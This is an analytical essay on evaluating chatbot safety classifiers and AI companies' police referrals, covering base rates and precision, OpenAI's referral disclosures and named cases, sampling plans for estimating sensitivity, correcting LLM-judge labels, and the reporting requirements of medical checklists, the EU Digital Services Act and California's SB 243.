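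Suppose that 72,000 of the false flags are plainly harmless once someone reads the whole conversation, such as the plot of a crime novel. Reviewers dismiss 99.9% of these and pass on 72. The other 8,000 come from users who wrote realistic threats they did not intend to carry out. Reviewers dismiss only 60% of these and pass on 3,200. Although the reviewers dismissed 96% of all false flags, which would look respectable in an evaluation, the company now reports 3,272 innocent people along with the 65 attackers, and precision falls from 7.5% to 1.9%.

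The overlap can also raise the number of true reports slightly, because the attackers the classifier catches are probably the more explicit ones. Reviewers might keep all 72 of them instead of 65, an increase of 11%, but the number of false reports quadrupled in this example.

A later stage of review helps most when it has information that earlier stages lacked. OpenAI's reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and at a user's behaviour over time, which should clear many novelists. It won't clear someone who writes about revenge every night and would never act on it. The police can find out things that the chats can't show, such as whether the person has guns or a record of violence. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, while OpenAI had the violent chats. Each was weak evidence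 alone, but together they might have been much stronger because they came from different sources.

This is a good reason to refer some uncertain cases, but the police are then doing another stage of screening. They should treat the report as a reason to look into someone, not as a finding that the person is dangerous. That distinction may get lost when a report passes through several agencies. OpenAI's report about a Brazilian user went to the FBI, then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and then to the state police. Forwarding a report without checking it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the person is dangerous, although a local officer may reasonably find a message from the FBI more alarming than one from a chatbot company.

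### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and claimed that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company also didn't say how many users or conversations it had screened, or how many flags its staff had reviewed and dismissed.

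We can still infer from the number of referrals that an ordinary user has very little chance of being reported by mistake. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week, compared with 865 in the invented example before the in-depth investigation. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users by then, so even if every referral had been a mistake, OpenAI would have wrongly reported only about one user in five million that quarter.

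But a company can make few referrals and still be wrong about most of them. Precision was 5% if 10 of the 200 people were planning an attack, and 95% if 190 were. The total also doesn't show how many attackers OpenAI missed. A rise to 400 next quarter could come from an increase in violent users, a lower threshold for referral, better detection or growth in the number of users overall.

OpenAI publishes exact counts of its other contacts with the authorities. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, as well as 126,597 reports the company made to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI could therefore count referrals for violence as carefully. Judging whether those referrals were right is harder, because a reviewer can usually tell whether an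 image is illegal but can't tell from a conversation what the user will go on to do.

To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian user and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases can't establish how often 200 referrals were right, and a company will naturally choose its best ones. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) covered the Brazilian arrest on June 27, so OpenAI must have made that referral before July, outside the quarter.

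OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will explain how its systems detect, investigate and respond to violence and other harms, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes, "relevant data" and findings on how effective the safeguards are. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular metric, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The report could therefore include many examples but not the data needed to calculate precision.

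Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat or pausing an account does far less harm than a police visit, so these responses can be worthwhile at a much lower precision. The Community Safety Report will be hard to interpret if it combines them with police referrals in one total.

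### Who can say that the flag was right?

A company could publish every number Rijo asks for and still not know the precision of its referrals, because calculating precision requires deciding which of the referred people were true cases. Clinicians can read a conversation and agree that it expresses suicidal thoughts. But if a true case is a person who would have attacked someone, reading the conversation cannot establish whether the referral was correct. The only other evidence is whether an attack follows, and the police response may prevent one.

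A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that OpenAI alerted the authorities and that he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats* reports that he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill.

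The Brazilian user was a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, allegedly to avoid paying child support, and to attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters for labelling the conversation, because the replies could show whether it was planning or fiction.

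Anthropic has reported at least one user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company informed the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony in Florida. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a "diary".

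In a fourth case, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg, France, asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that the FBI alerted the French authorities, and that RAID, a police tactical unit, arrested him on April 3, 2026. Officers found no weapon in his home. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, but doctors hospitalised the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, against his will.

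| Case | What the courts or police established | Would there have been an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Florida | Guilty plea to stalking and written threats | Unknown |
| Farmer in Brazil | No verdict reported; lawyer denies guilt | Unknown |
| Woman in Florida | Charged with a written threat | Unknown |
| Man in Strasbourg | No weapon found, case dropped | Unknown |

The Florida man's guilty plea is the firmest outcome of the four. But writing such a threat is a crime in Florida, so a conviction for written threats confirms only that he wrote the words, which is also what the classifier detected. Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias, in which a test looks more accurate than it is because its own result helps determine who counts as ill. The stalking charge is better evidence because it concerns his behaviour towards a real woman.

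The OECD's public database of AI incidents includes AI-generated summaries of two of the cases. *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (OECD, 2026) states that the report "plausibly prevented harm", which is fair. *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (OECD, 2026) credits the arrest with the "prevention of potential harm", although the man denies the crime, so a researcher who used such a database to count successes would be counting arrests.

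Precision can take almost any value, depending on what counts as a true case. Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police, 20 of whom would have attacked someone. The police stop all 20, and prosecutors charge 120 of the 200 with making threats. If a true case is someone who commits an attack, precision is 0%, because no attack happened. If it is someone who is charged, precision is 60%. If it is someone who would have attacked, precision is 10%. The public cares about this last figure, but nobody can observe it. Murphy's remark about suicide, that prevention produces no data, applies even more strongly here, because the police intervene much more forcefully than a psychiatrist who changes a prescription.

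Some evidence can narrow the range. Police may find that a person had bought a weapon, followed the intended victim or visited the planned site. Any of these is stronger evidence of danger than words alone, though a gun is weaker evidence in Florida than in Strasbourg because many more Floridians own guns. A company could also try to find out how many of the users it banned but didn't refer later hurt anyone. If hardly any did, the users just above the referral threshold were probably not very dangerous either. But OpenAI would usually learn of a former user's crime only if the police or the press named the user, and asking the police to look up thousands of banned users would itself be a mass referral.

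Whether the flag in the Strasbourg case was correct also depends on what it was for. It was probably wrong as a prediction of murder, though it may have correctly identified a man who was seriously ill. But if the aim was to get him psychiatric care, sending a tactical unit was a terrible way to do it.

### Judging a threshold by one known miss

After the shooting, the June 2025 decision looks like an obvious mistake. People reliably overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to judge as if they didn't know it.

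Whether OpenAI should have referred the account depends on how many accounts looked as alarming as this one that June. If there were ten, and one of their owners went on to kill eight people, the company's rule was indefensible. If there were 20,000, referring them all would have meant reporting 19,999 people who did nothing of the kind. O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

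O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that revises its criteria after a known miss will make sure they cover that case. A rule that referred every user who mentioned a gun would pass the same test. The value of the new criteria depends on how many future attackers they will identify and how many other people they will flag.

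Suppose the company in the invented example responds to a tragedy by telling its reviewers to be less strict. They now keep 95% of the attackers instead of 90%, but dismiss only 97% of the false alarms instead of 99%. They refer about 68 attackers instead of 65, and 2,400 innocent people instead of 800. That is about 440 more false referrals for each additional attacker, although the average is still only about 35 per attacker. About 12 of the 80 attackers would still go unreported. If one of them killed someone, that conversation would look just as damning in the newspapers, and the company would face the same demand to loosen its criteria.

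False referrals rarely create pressure to refer fewer people, because a family that had a pointless police visit has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Some of OpenAI's own employees wanted to call the police eight months before anyone was shot, though, so not all criticism of the June decision is hindsight. They judged the conversations without knowing what would happen, which is the right way to judge them. Their alarm doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong, because other users who never hurt anyone may have alarmed them just as much. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts* mentions that staff had urged the company to notify the police about other violent conversations and that its leaders did not always do so. What those users went on to do would be far better evidence about the threshold than Tumbler Ridge alone.

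It's also unclear whether a referral from OpenAI would have made the police look again at Van Rootselaar, or prevented the shooting. They already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had returned the guns they removed. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) cites crime experts who say the police or other authorities may also have missed chances to intervene.

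### The case for many false referrals

The strongest argument for a lower threshold is that preventing a mass killing justifies a great many mistakes, and none of the points above answers it. Five of the dead in Tumbler Ridge were children of 12 or 13, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page on which the law firm seeks the victims' families as clients. An unnecessary conversation with a police officer seems minor by comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

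The arithmetic strongly supports this argument. In the invented example with the stricter reviewers, suppose that one in ten people planning an attack would carry it out, that a referral has a one in five chance of stopping them, and that a completed attack kills eight people. Each correct referral then saves 0.16 lives on average. The company's 65 correct referrals save about 10 lives, and it makes 800 false ones, or about 77 for each life saved. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when setting safety rules. By that standard, the referrals are worthwhile if a false one does less than about $130,000 of harm. Most people would probably accept this trade, even though more than nine in ten of the referrals are wrong.

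With the more lenient reviewers, the additional referrals are harder to justify. They save one life for about 2,800 false referrals, so they are worthwhile only if each false referral does less than about $3,600 of harm. A short, polite visit might do less harm than that, but 54 days in custody would do more, and so would an armed raid, especially on someone in a psychiatric crisis, where a frightened person or a nervous officer could turn a false alarm into a death. The estimate also assumes eight deaths per attack, which is high because many threats are against one person.

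So a referral can be justified at low precision even if some of what the police might do after it is not. An officer who starts by checking for guns and previous complaints, and then perhaps talks to the person, can clear most innocent people with little harm to them. A force that treats every report as an imminent massacre will do much more harm with the same 800 names. The company chooses the threshold but doesn't control the response, so it can't easily estimate how much harm its mistakes will do. That harm also varies by country, because OpenAI has users in places where the police are violent or where the authorities treat some opinions as threats.

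Like school monitoring, police referrals may stop people from confiding. The woman in Bonita Springs seems not to have expected anyone to read her "diary". Other people with violent thoughts may now avoid telling chatbots about them, though doing so might have calmed some of them down.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI didn't make them quickly, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. A legislature is better suited than a company to decide how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one killing. But a standard written in words such as "credible" and "imminent" doesn't fix that number, because the number also depends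 on the base rate. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Canadian rate of gun deaths that is about a sixth of the American rate. If planned attacks differed by the same factor (a crude assumption, since gun deaths include suicides), reviewers with a precision of 7.5% in the United States would have a precision of about 1.3% in Canada, even if they applied the same criteria equally well in both countries.

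## What an evaluation report should state

A legislature can decide how many false referrals, banners and alerts to parents to accept only if companies report how many occur. The table below shows what a report should state for a hypothetical classifier that screens 10 million conversations a day for suicidal thoughts, of which 0.1% are true cases. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.2%.

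| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| True case | The user expresses current suicidal thoughts of their own. Fiction, jokes and worry about someone else do not count. |
| Unit | One conversation |
| Threshold | A score of 0.80 or higher, in use since August 1 |
| Action | The chatbot shows a helpline banner. The company notifies nobody. |
| Test set | 5,000 conversations, 1,000 of them true cases (20%). The classifier flagged 900 true cases and 8 others. |
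| Prevalence in deployment | 0.1% |
| Flagged, true case | 9,000 a day |
| Flagged, not a case | 19,980 a day |
| Not flagged, true case | 1,000 a day |
| Not flagged, not a case | 9,970,020 a day |
| Precision | 31% (95% confidence interval 28% to 34%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% (87% to 92%) |
| Precision at other prevalences | 82% at 1%, 4.3% at 0.01% |
| Reference labels | Two clinicians read each conversation without seeing its score, and a third settled disagreements. When at least one of the two saw a true case, both did 80% of the time. |
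| Languages and age groups | The same figures for each group |

The classifier flags 28,980 conversations a day, or about 3.2 for each true case it finds.

### The reason for each line

The definition of a correct flag comes first because it can change precision more than any improvement to the classifier. In the invented example about Claude.ai's banner, the same flags had a precision of 92% if fiction about suicide counted as correct and 12% if it didn't. The company should settle the definition before anyone labels a conversation, because reviewers may otherwise be tempted to relabel the classifier's embarrassing mistakes as borderline cases.

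The report should state whether its unit is the message, the conversation or the user, because error rates for conversations don't carry over to messages or users. A company that also suspends accounts needs a second set of figures, calculated per user.

The report should date the threshold because the figures hold only while it stays the same. If the classifier is a prompted language model, rewording the prompt can have the same effect as moving a threshold, so the report should also identify the versions of the prompt and model. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for studies of medical tests, includes an item on whether researchers chose the cut-off in advance. A developer who tries fifty thresholds on a test set and reports the best one will usually get worse results on new data.

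Readers need to know what action a flag triggers to judge whether 31% precision is good enough. At that precision, acting is worthwhile if the benefit of acting on a true positive is at least 2.2 times the harm of acting on a false positive. Showing a banner probably meets this condition easily, but calling the police might not.

The report gives results from both the test set and real traffic so that readers can compare them. On the test set, precision was 99.1% (900 of 908 flags), which converts to 31% at a prevalence of 0.1%. This agrees with the live result. If clinicians had found that only 10% of live flags were right, that would probably have meant the harmless conversations in the test set were too easy to classify. The converted figure is much less certain than the live one because it relies on only eight false positives. The confidence interval for the false positive rate alone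 would put precision between 19% and 51%.

If a report gives the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, readers can calculate other measures themselves. They can do this for Verily's filter, but not from the abstract of the five-prompt study, which gives no false positive rates.

Reporting precision at other prevalences helps anyone who wants to use the classifier on different traffic, and helps the original company interpret changes in precision. If the prevalence doubled to 0.2%, perhaps after news of a celebrity's suicide, precision would rise from 31% to 47% even though the classifier had not improved. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that they "are not fixed test properties", so the company should measure them again when its users change.

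Agreement between clinicians shows how much of the precision figure depends on judgement. Suppose two clinicians read 1,000 flagged conversations. Both call 270 of them true cases, and they disagree on another 67. They agree on 93% of the conversations, but much of that agreement is on conversations that are obviously harmless. If a third clinician reviews the 67 disputed cases and accepts 40, precision is 31%. It would be 27% if only the unanimous cases counted, and 34% if all the disputed ones counted too. This range is about as wide as the confidence interval, but unlike the interval, it won't narrow if the clinicians read more conversations.

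Overall figures can also hide a classifier that works badly for some users. The invented classifier's results could break down like this:

| | Conversations a day | True cases | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 94% | 0.17% | 36% |
| Other languages | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 54% | 0.50% | 9.8% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 0.20% | 31% |

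The classifier misses almost half of the true cases in other languages, yet its overall sensitivity is 90%. A company should also report error rates for each age group, where it knows users' ages, because precision alone can mislead. With identical error rates, precision would be 58% in an age group with a prevalence of 0.3% and 18% in one with a prevalence of 0.05%.

### How many conversations clinicians have to read

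Precision is easy to measure from a random sample of flags. With 1,000 flags and a precision of 31%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.029$$

or about three percentage points either way. With 100 flags, it would be about nine points. The company should spread the sample over several weeks, because a single day may be unusual, and should avoid taking many conversations from the same user. A language that accounts for 1% of flags would contribute only about 10 of the 1,000, so rarer languages need larger samples of their own.

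Sensitivity is much harder to measure. The 1,000 missed cases are spread among 9,971,020 unflagged conversations, or about one in 10,000. If clinicians read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they would find one missed case on average, and 37% of the time they would find none. Even if they found one, sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 99.7%.

A better plan is to use the classifier's scores to choose which conversations clinicians read. Clinicians should read more of the conversations just below the threshold, because they are far more likely to be missed cases than conversations with scores near zero. The next table divides an average day's conversations into four groups, or strata, by score.

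| Score | Conversations | Read | True cases found | Conversations each one stands for | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher (flagged) | 28,980 | 1,000 | 310 | 29 | 8,984 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 200,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 33 | 200 |
| Below 0.20 | 9,751,020 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,876 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 11,000 | 386 | | 9,884 |

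The clinicians read a tenth of the conversations with scores from 0.50 to 0.80, so each true case they found there stands for ten. In general, if a group has $N_h$ conversations and clinicians find $m_h$ true cases among the $n_h$ they read, the estimated number of true cases in the group is

$$N_h \times \frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

Sensitivity is the estimate for the flagged group divided by the total, 8,984 ÷ 9,884, or 91%. Without the weights, it would be calculated as 310 ÷ 386, or 80%, which is wrong because clinicians read a much larger share of some groups than of others.

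Under this plan, clinicians find 76 missed cases among 10,000 unflagged conversations, compared with about one in the random sample. But the estimate for the lowest group is very imprecise. In this example, that group contains 100 true cases, and the clinicians found none because they read only 2,000 of its nearly 10 million conversations. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with up to about 14,600 missed cases in the group. If they had found one, it would have counted as 4,876 cases, and the estimated sensitivity would have dropped from 91% to 61%.

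A single mislabeled conversation in the lowest group would have the same effect, so a second clinician should check every unflagged conversation that the first labels a true case. To show that the lowest group contains no more than 1,000 missed cases, clinicians would have to read about 29,000 of its conversations and find no missed cases. A report based on the table alone should state that sensitivity is 91% among conversations with a score of at least 0.20, and that the number of cases below that score is poorly known.

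The clinicians must not know which conversations the classifier flagged, since a flag could influence their decision. The simplest way to ensure this is to mix all four groups before the clinicians see them. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for models that predict or diagnose illness, lists any such steps among the details researchers should report.

### What the curves hide

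Developers often publish a curve covering all possible thresholds. The table shows the invented classifier's precision at three thresholds, both on a test set with 20% true cases and on the real traffic.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision on traffic | Flags a day | Missed cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 97% | 2% | 92.4% | 4.6% | 209,500 | 300 |
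| Chosen | 90% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 31% | 28,980 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 78% | 8,998 | 3,000 |

On a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, all three thresholds would lie within the first two millimetres of a 10-centimetre horizontal axis. A reader couldn't see the difference between a classifier that raises 9,000 flags a day and one that raises more than 200,000.

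The area under the curve is no more helpful. A competing classifier might also catch 90% of true cases but wrongly flag 2% of other conversations, ten times the first classifier's rate. If each curve consists of straight lines through its one known point, the areas are 0.949 for the first classifier and 0.940 for the second. Most readers would consider the two equally good, although their precision on the traffic would be 31% and 4.3% respectively.

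A precision-recall curve avoids part of this problem because it shows precision directly. But that precision is calculated on the test set, where true cases are 200 times as common as in the traffic. On the test set, precision falls only from 99.9% to 92.4% as sensitivity rises from 70% to 97%. A team would probably pick the lenient threshold, since it catches another 27% of true cases and precision seems to drop only slightly. On real traffic, the same change would reduce precision from 78% to 4.6%.

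A program that flags conversations at random has a precision equal to the prevalence in the test set, so an average precision of 0.5 is no better than guessing on a balanced set but far better than guessing at a prevalence of 0.1%. A developer can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to recalculate the precision at each point on the precision-recall curve for the deployment prevalence. The developer should also mark the chosen threshold on the curve, because the classifier will run only at that threshold.

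### Correcting the errors of an LLM judge

Clinicians are expensive, so companies are likely to use an LLM judge for some of the reading. The judge's mistakes then distort the estimate, and a larger sample won't remove the distortion. Suppose a judge reads all 28,980 flagged conversations and calls 40% of them true cases, when the true share is 31%. An ordinary confidence interval would extend only about half a percentage point either side of 40%, so it would exclude the true value.

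Angelopoulos and colleagues published a solution in *Science* in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large sample and people label a small random part of it, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's estimate. For example, clinicians could read 1,000 of the flags that the judge has read:

| | Clinicians: true case | Clinicians: not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
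| Judge: true case | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| Judge: not a case | 20 | 580 | 600 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The judge counted 400 true cases and the clinicians counted 310, so the judge overestimated the rate by 9 percentage points. It labeled 40% of all the flags as true cases, and subtracting the 9 points gives 31%. The clinicians' labels alone would have given the same estimate, but adding the judge's labels reduces the margin of error from 2.9 points to 2.2. Without the judge, the clinicians would have needed to read about 1,750 flags to get the same margin.

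A judge that often disagrees with the clinicians could widen the margin, so a later version of the method gives a poor judge less weight. Fisch and colleagues (2024) extended the method to stratified samples, with a separate correction for each group. This suits the sampling plan above, because a judge probably makes more mistakes when judging borderline conversations than ones about recipes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct a flag rate for the LLM judge's errors, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. This is convenient when a team has already measured those error rates on a separate set of labeled examples, but the rates must also hold for the conversations the judge is now classifying.

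Among the flags in the table, the judge's specificity is 84% (580 of 690), and the correction gives the right answer, 31%. If the team had instead used a specificity of 99%, measured on easier conversations, the correction would have given 42%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Clinicians should therefore label a random sample of the same conversations that the judge classifies.

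A judge is most useful for the conversations with the lowest scores, where the clinicians found nothing. Suppose it screens 500,000 of them, and clinicians check everything it flags. If it wrongly flags 0.84%, as Slingshot's judge did in the random sample of Ash's conversations, the clinicians will read about 4,200 conversations. They would find about five true cases, each representing 19.5 cases in the lowest-scoring group. The estimate for that group is then about 100 cases, and the overall sensitivity is 90% (confidence interval 87% to 92%). These are the figures in the model report.

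The sensitivity estimate depends on the judge finding every true case among the 500,000 conversations. A random sample can't test this because it would contain almost no true cases. The company could instead collect conversations known to contain hidden signs of risk, such as the private code one Ash user invented, and see how many the judge recognises. If the judge found only one in ten of the low-scoring cases, the real sensitivity would be about 83%, which is lower than the estimate but much better than the 37% that the clinicians' 2,000 readings couldn't rule out.

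### What existing rules require

Two of the checklists that researchers could follow come from medicine. Bossuyt and colleagues list 30 items to report in studies of diagnostic tests, including confidence intervals and a table comparing the test's results with the reference labels (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). They also ask researchers to report what other conditions were found in people without the disease. For a chatbot classifier, this would mean reporting the kinds of harmless conversation in the test set, which would have helped readers of the Verily study.

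STARD-AI extends STARD to tests that use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps STARD's core principles and puts more emphasis on where the data came from, who labeled it, external testing and fairness. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* suggests that TRIPOD may be more suitable when a model estimates someone's probability of developing a condition. A detector of suicidal thoughts therefore fits STARD-AI, and a model that predicts suicide fits TRIPOD+AI.

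In their checklist, Collins and colleagues ask for the number of people with and without the outcome, and for performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. When labeling requires judgement, they also ask for the labelers' qualifications and demographic characteristics. But researchers choose their own measures of performance, so a study could follow the checklist and report only the area under a ROC curve. The item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, not to those that only test one.

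Both checklists are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them, and researchers often ignore them. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% included the table with all four counts.

The EU's Digital Services Act is binding law, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a template for the reports that online services must publish under it. Services must state the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, with separate rows for each classifier. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must also break the figures down by language. Companies must describe their method and give some measure of how much illegal or prohibited content people see, such as its share of all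 views.

This is the only one of these rules that explicitly requires a precision figure, but it has two large gaps. First, the figures cover only "automatically removed content". A helpline banner removes nothing, and a user who mentions suicidal thoughts has probably not broken any rule, so a company could comply without reporting on its crisis classifier. Second, the regulation doesn't specify what kind of sample to use. The invented company could enter its precision on the test set, 0.99, or its precision on real traffic, 0.31, in the same cell. It would also have to enter its accuracy of 0.998, which would make the classifier look good whichever precision it reported.

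Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the EU's Digital Services Act mostly demands counts, such as removals and appeals, which can't show whether moderation is accurate. In late 2024, for example, the number of posts that Meta acted against for nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Meta had evidently made more mistakes, but nobody outside the company could calculate its precision, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

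Davy also says that the regulation on templates didn't address the definitions of the metrics. This is a little harsh, since the regulation names precision and recall, but it does let companies decide how to measure them.

A standard template doesn't guarantee sensible numbers either. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports in the new format from eight large social media platforms and found problems with all of them. YouTube, for instance, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

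The EU Digital Services Act also covers ChatGPT. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that human oversight and safeguards supplement the automated tools, but it leaves the figures to separate data tables. It also explains that OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. A reader who saw only the number of suspensions would therefore overestimate how many users had lost access, so an evaluation report should state exactly what each flag triggers.

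The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 1, 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not require error rates. The report may include only the listed information, so a company that wanted to disclose its classifier's precision would have to do so elsewhere.

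The invented company would report about 10.6 million referrals a year, or 76 million with the lenient threshold, although the number of users with suicidal thoughts would be the same. A high count could mean that a company has many distressed users, a sensitive classifier, or a classifier that is often wrong. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the bill would have required a count of detected suicidal thoughts and regular independent audits. The count would have had the same problem, but the auditors could have checked a sample of the flags.

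| | STARD 2015 | TRIPOD+AI | EU template | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four counts | Yes | No, only totals with and without the outcome | No | No |
| Precision and recall | Can be calculated from the counts | Optional | Yes, for automatically removed content | No |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold | Yes | Only when developing a model | Only a general description of settings | No |
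| Prevalence in real use | No | No | A measure of exposure to prohibited content | No |
| Agreement between labelers | No | No | No | No |
| Results by group | Only if analysed | Yes | By language, for very large platforms | No |
| Number of actions taken | No | No | Yes | Yes, crisis referrals |

A regulator could fill most of the gaps in an evaluation report by asking for one more number, the share of a random sample of live flags that independent reviewers confirm. It should also ask for an estimate of missed cases, because a company can easily raise its precision by flagging fewer people.

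### Privacy, evasion and misleading headlines

All of this requires strangers to read private conversations, some about the worst moments of people's lives. Under the full plan, clinicians read about 13,200 conversations. If the company spreads these over a quarter, clinicians read one in 69,000 of all conversations, but about one in 2,600 of those the classifier flagged. People in distress therefore lose privacy disproportionately, and some of them may have chosen a chatbot because they didn't want to tell a person.

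Users lose less privacy if the company already has people reviewing flags, as OpenAI does for Trusted Contact, because it can calculate precision from the reviewers' existing decisions. It can remove names and other identifying details from the other conversations before clinicians see them. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would bias the results.

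Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a 2026 workshop on AI and suicide prevention suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations for researchers. Participants also broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to grade their own systems by their own rubrics. An outside body would address both concerns, but the conversations could also leak from it.

A company might reasonably decide that reading unflagged conversations is too intrusive. It should then publish the classifier's precision and say that it doesn't know the sensitivity. But a company that acts on flags without checking them is also making a choice about its users' privacy, because it may be reporting people to a parent or the police without knowing how often the flags are wrong.

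Publishing a threshold such as 0.80 would do little to help people evade detection, although companies may raise this objection too. Outsiders can't see a message's score, so they can't tell how to stay below the threshold. The full text of a prompt or a list of missed phrases would be much more useful to someone planning an attack, and the company can show these to an auditor in confidence. It is harder to decide whether to publish results by language. If a classifier for violent threats catches 94% of them in English but 54% in Bulgarian, publishing this could lead a would-be attacker to write in Bulgarian. A company could reasonably fix such a gap before announcing it, if a regulator knows about it and sets a deadline. The case for publishing is stronger for suicide risk, because few users have any reason to exploit the gap and Bulgarian speakers have a good reason to know about it.

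Journalists would probably misread some of the figures. A precision of 31% could lead to a headline saying that AI is wrong about seven in ten suicidal users, which confuses false flags with missed cases. Companies can make this less likely by publishing counts and stating what the chatbot does when it flags a conversation. For example, a report could state that of every 29 conversations in which the chatbot shows a helpline number, 9 involve a user with suicidal thoughts, compared with one in 1,000 conversations overall. A test-set precision of 99% is much easier to misread, because it doesn't show that most live flags are wrong.

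A greater danger is that companies will compete on precision. The invented company could raise its precision from 31% to 78% just by adopting the strict threshold, and journalists might praise the improvement. But each day 3,000 people with suicidal thoughts would not see the banner, up from 1,000.
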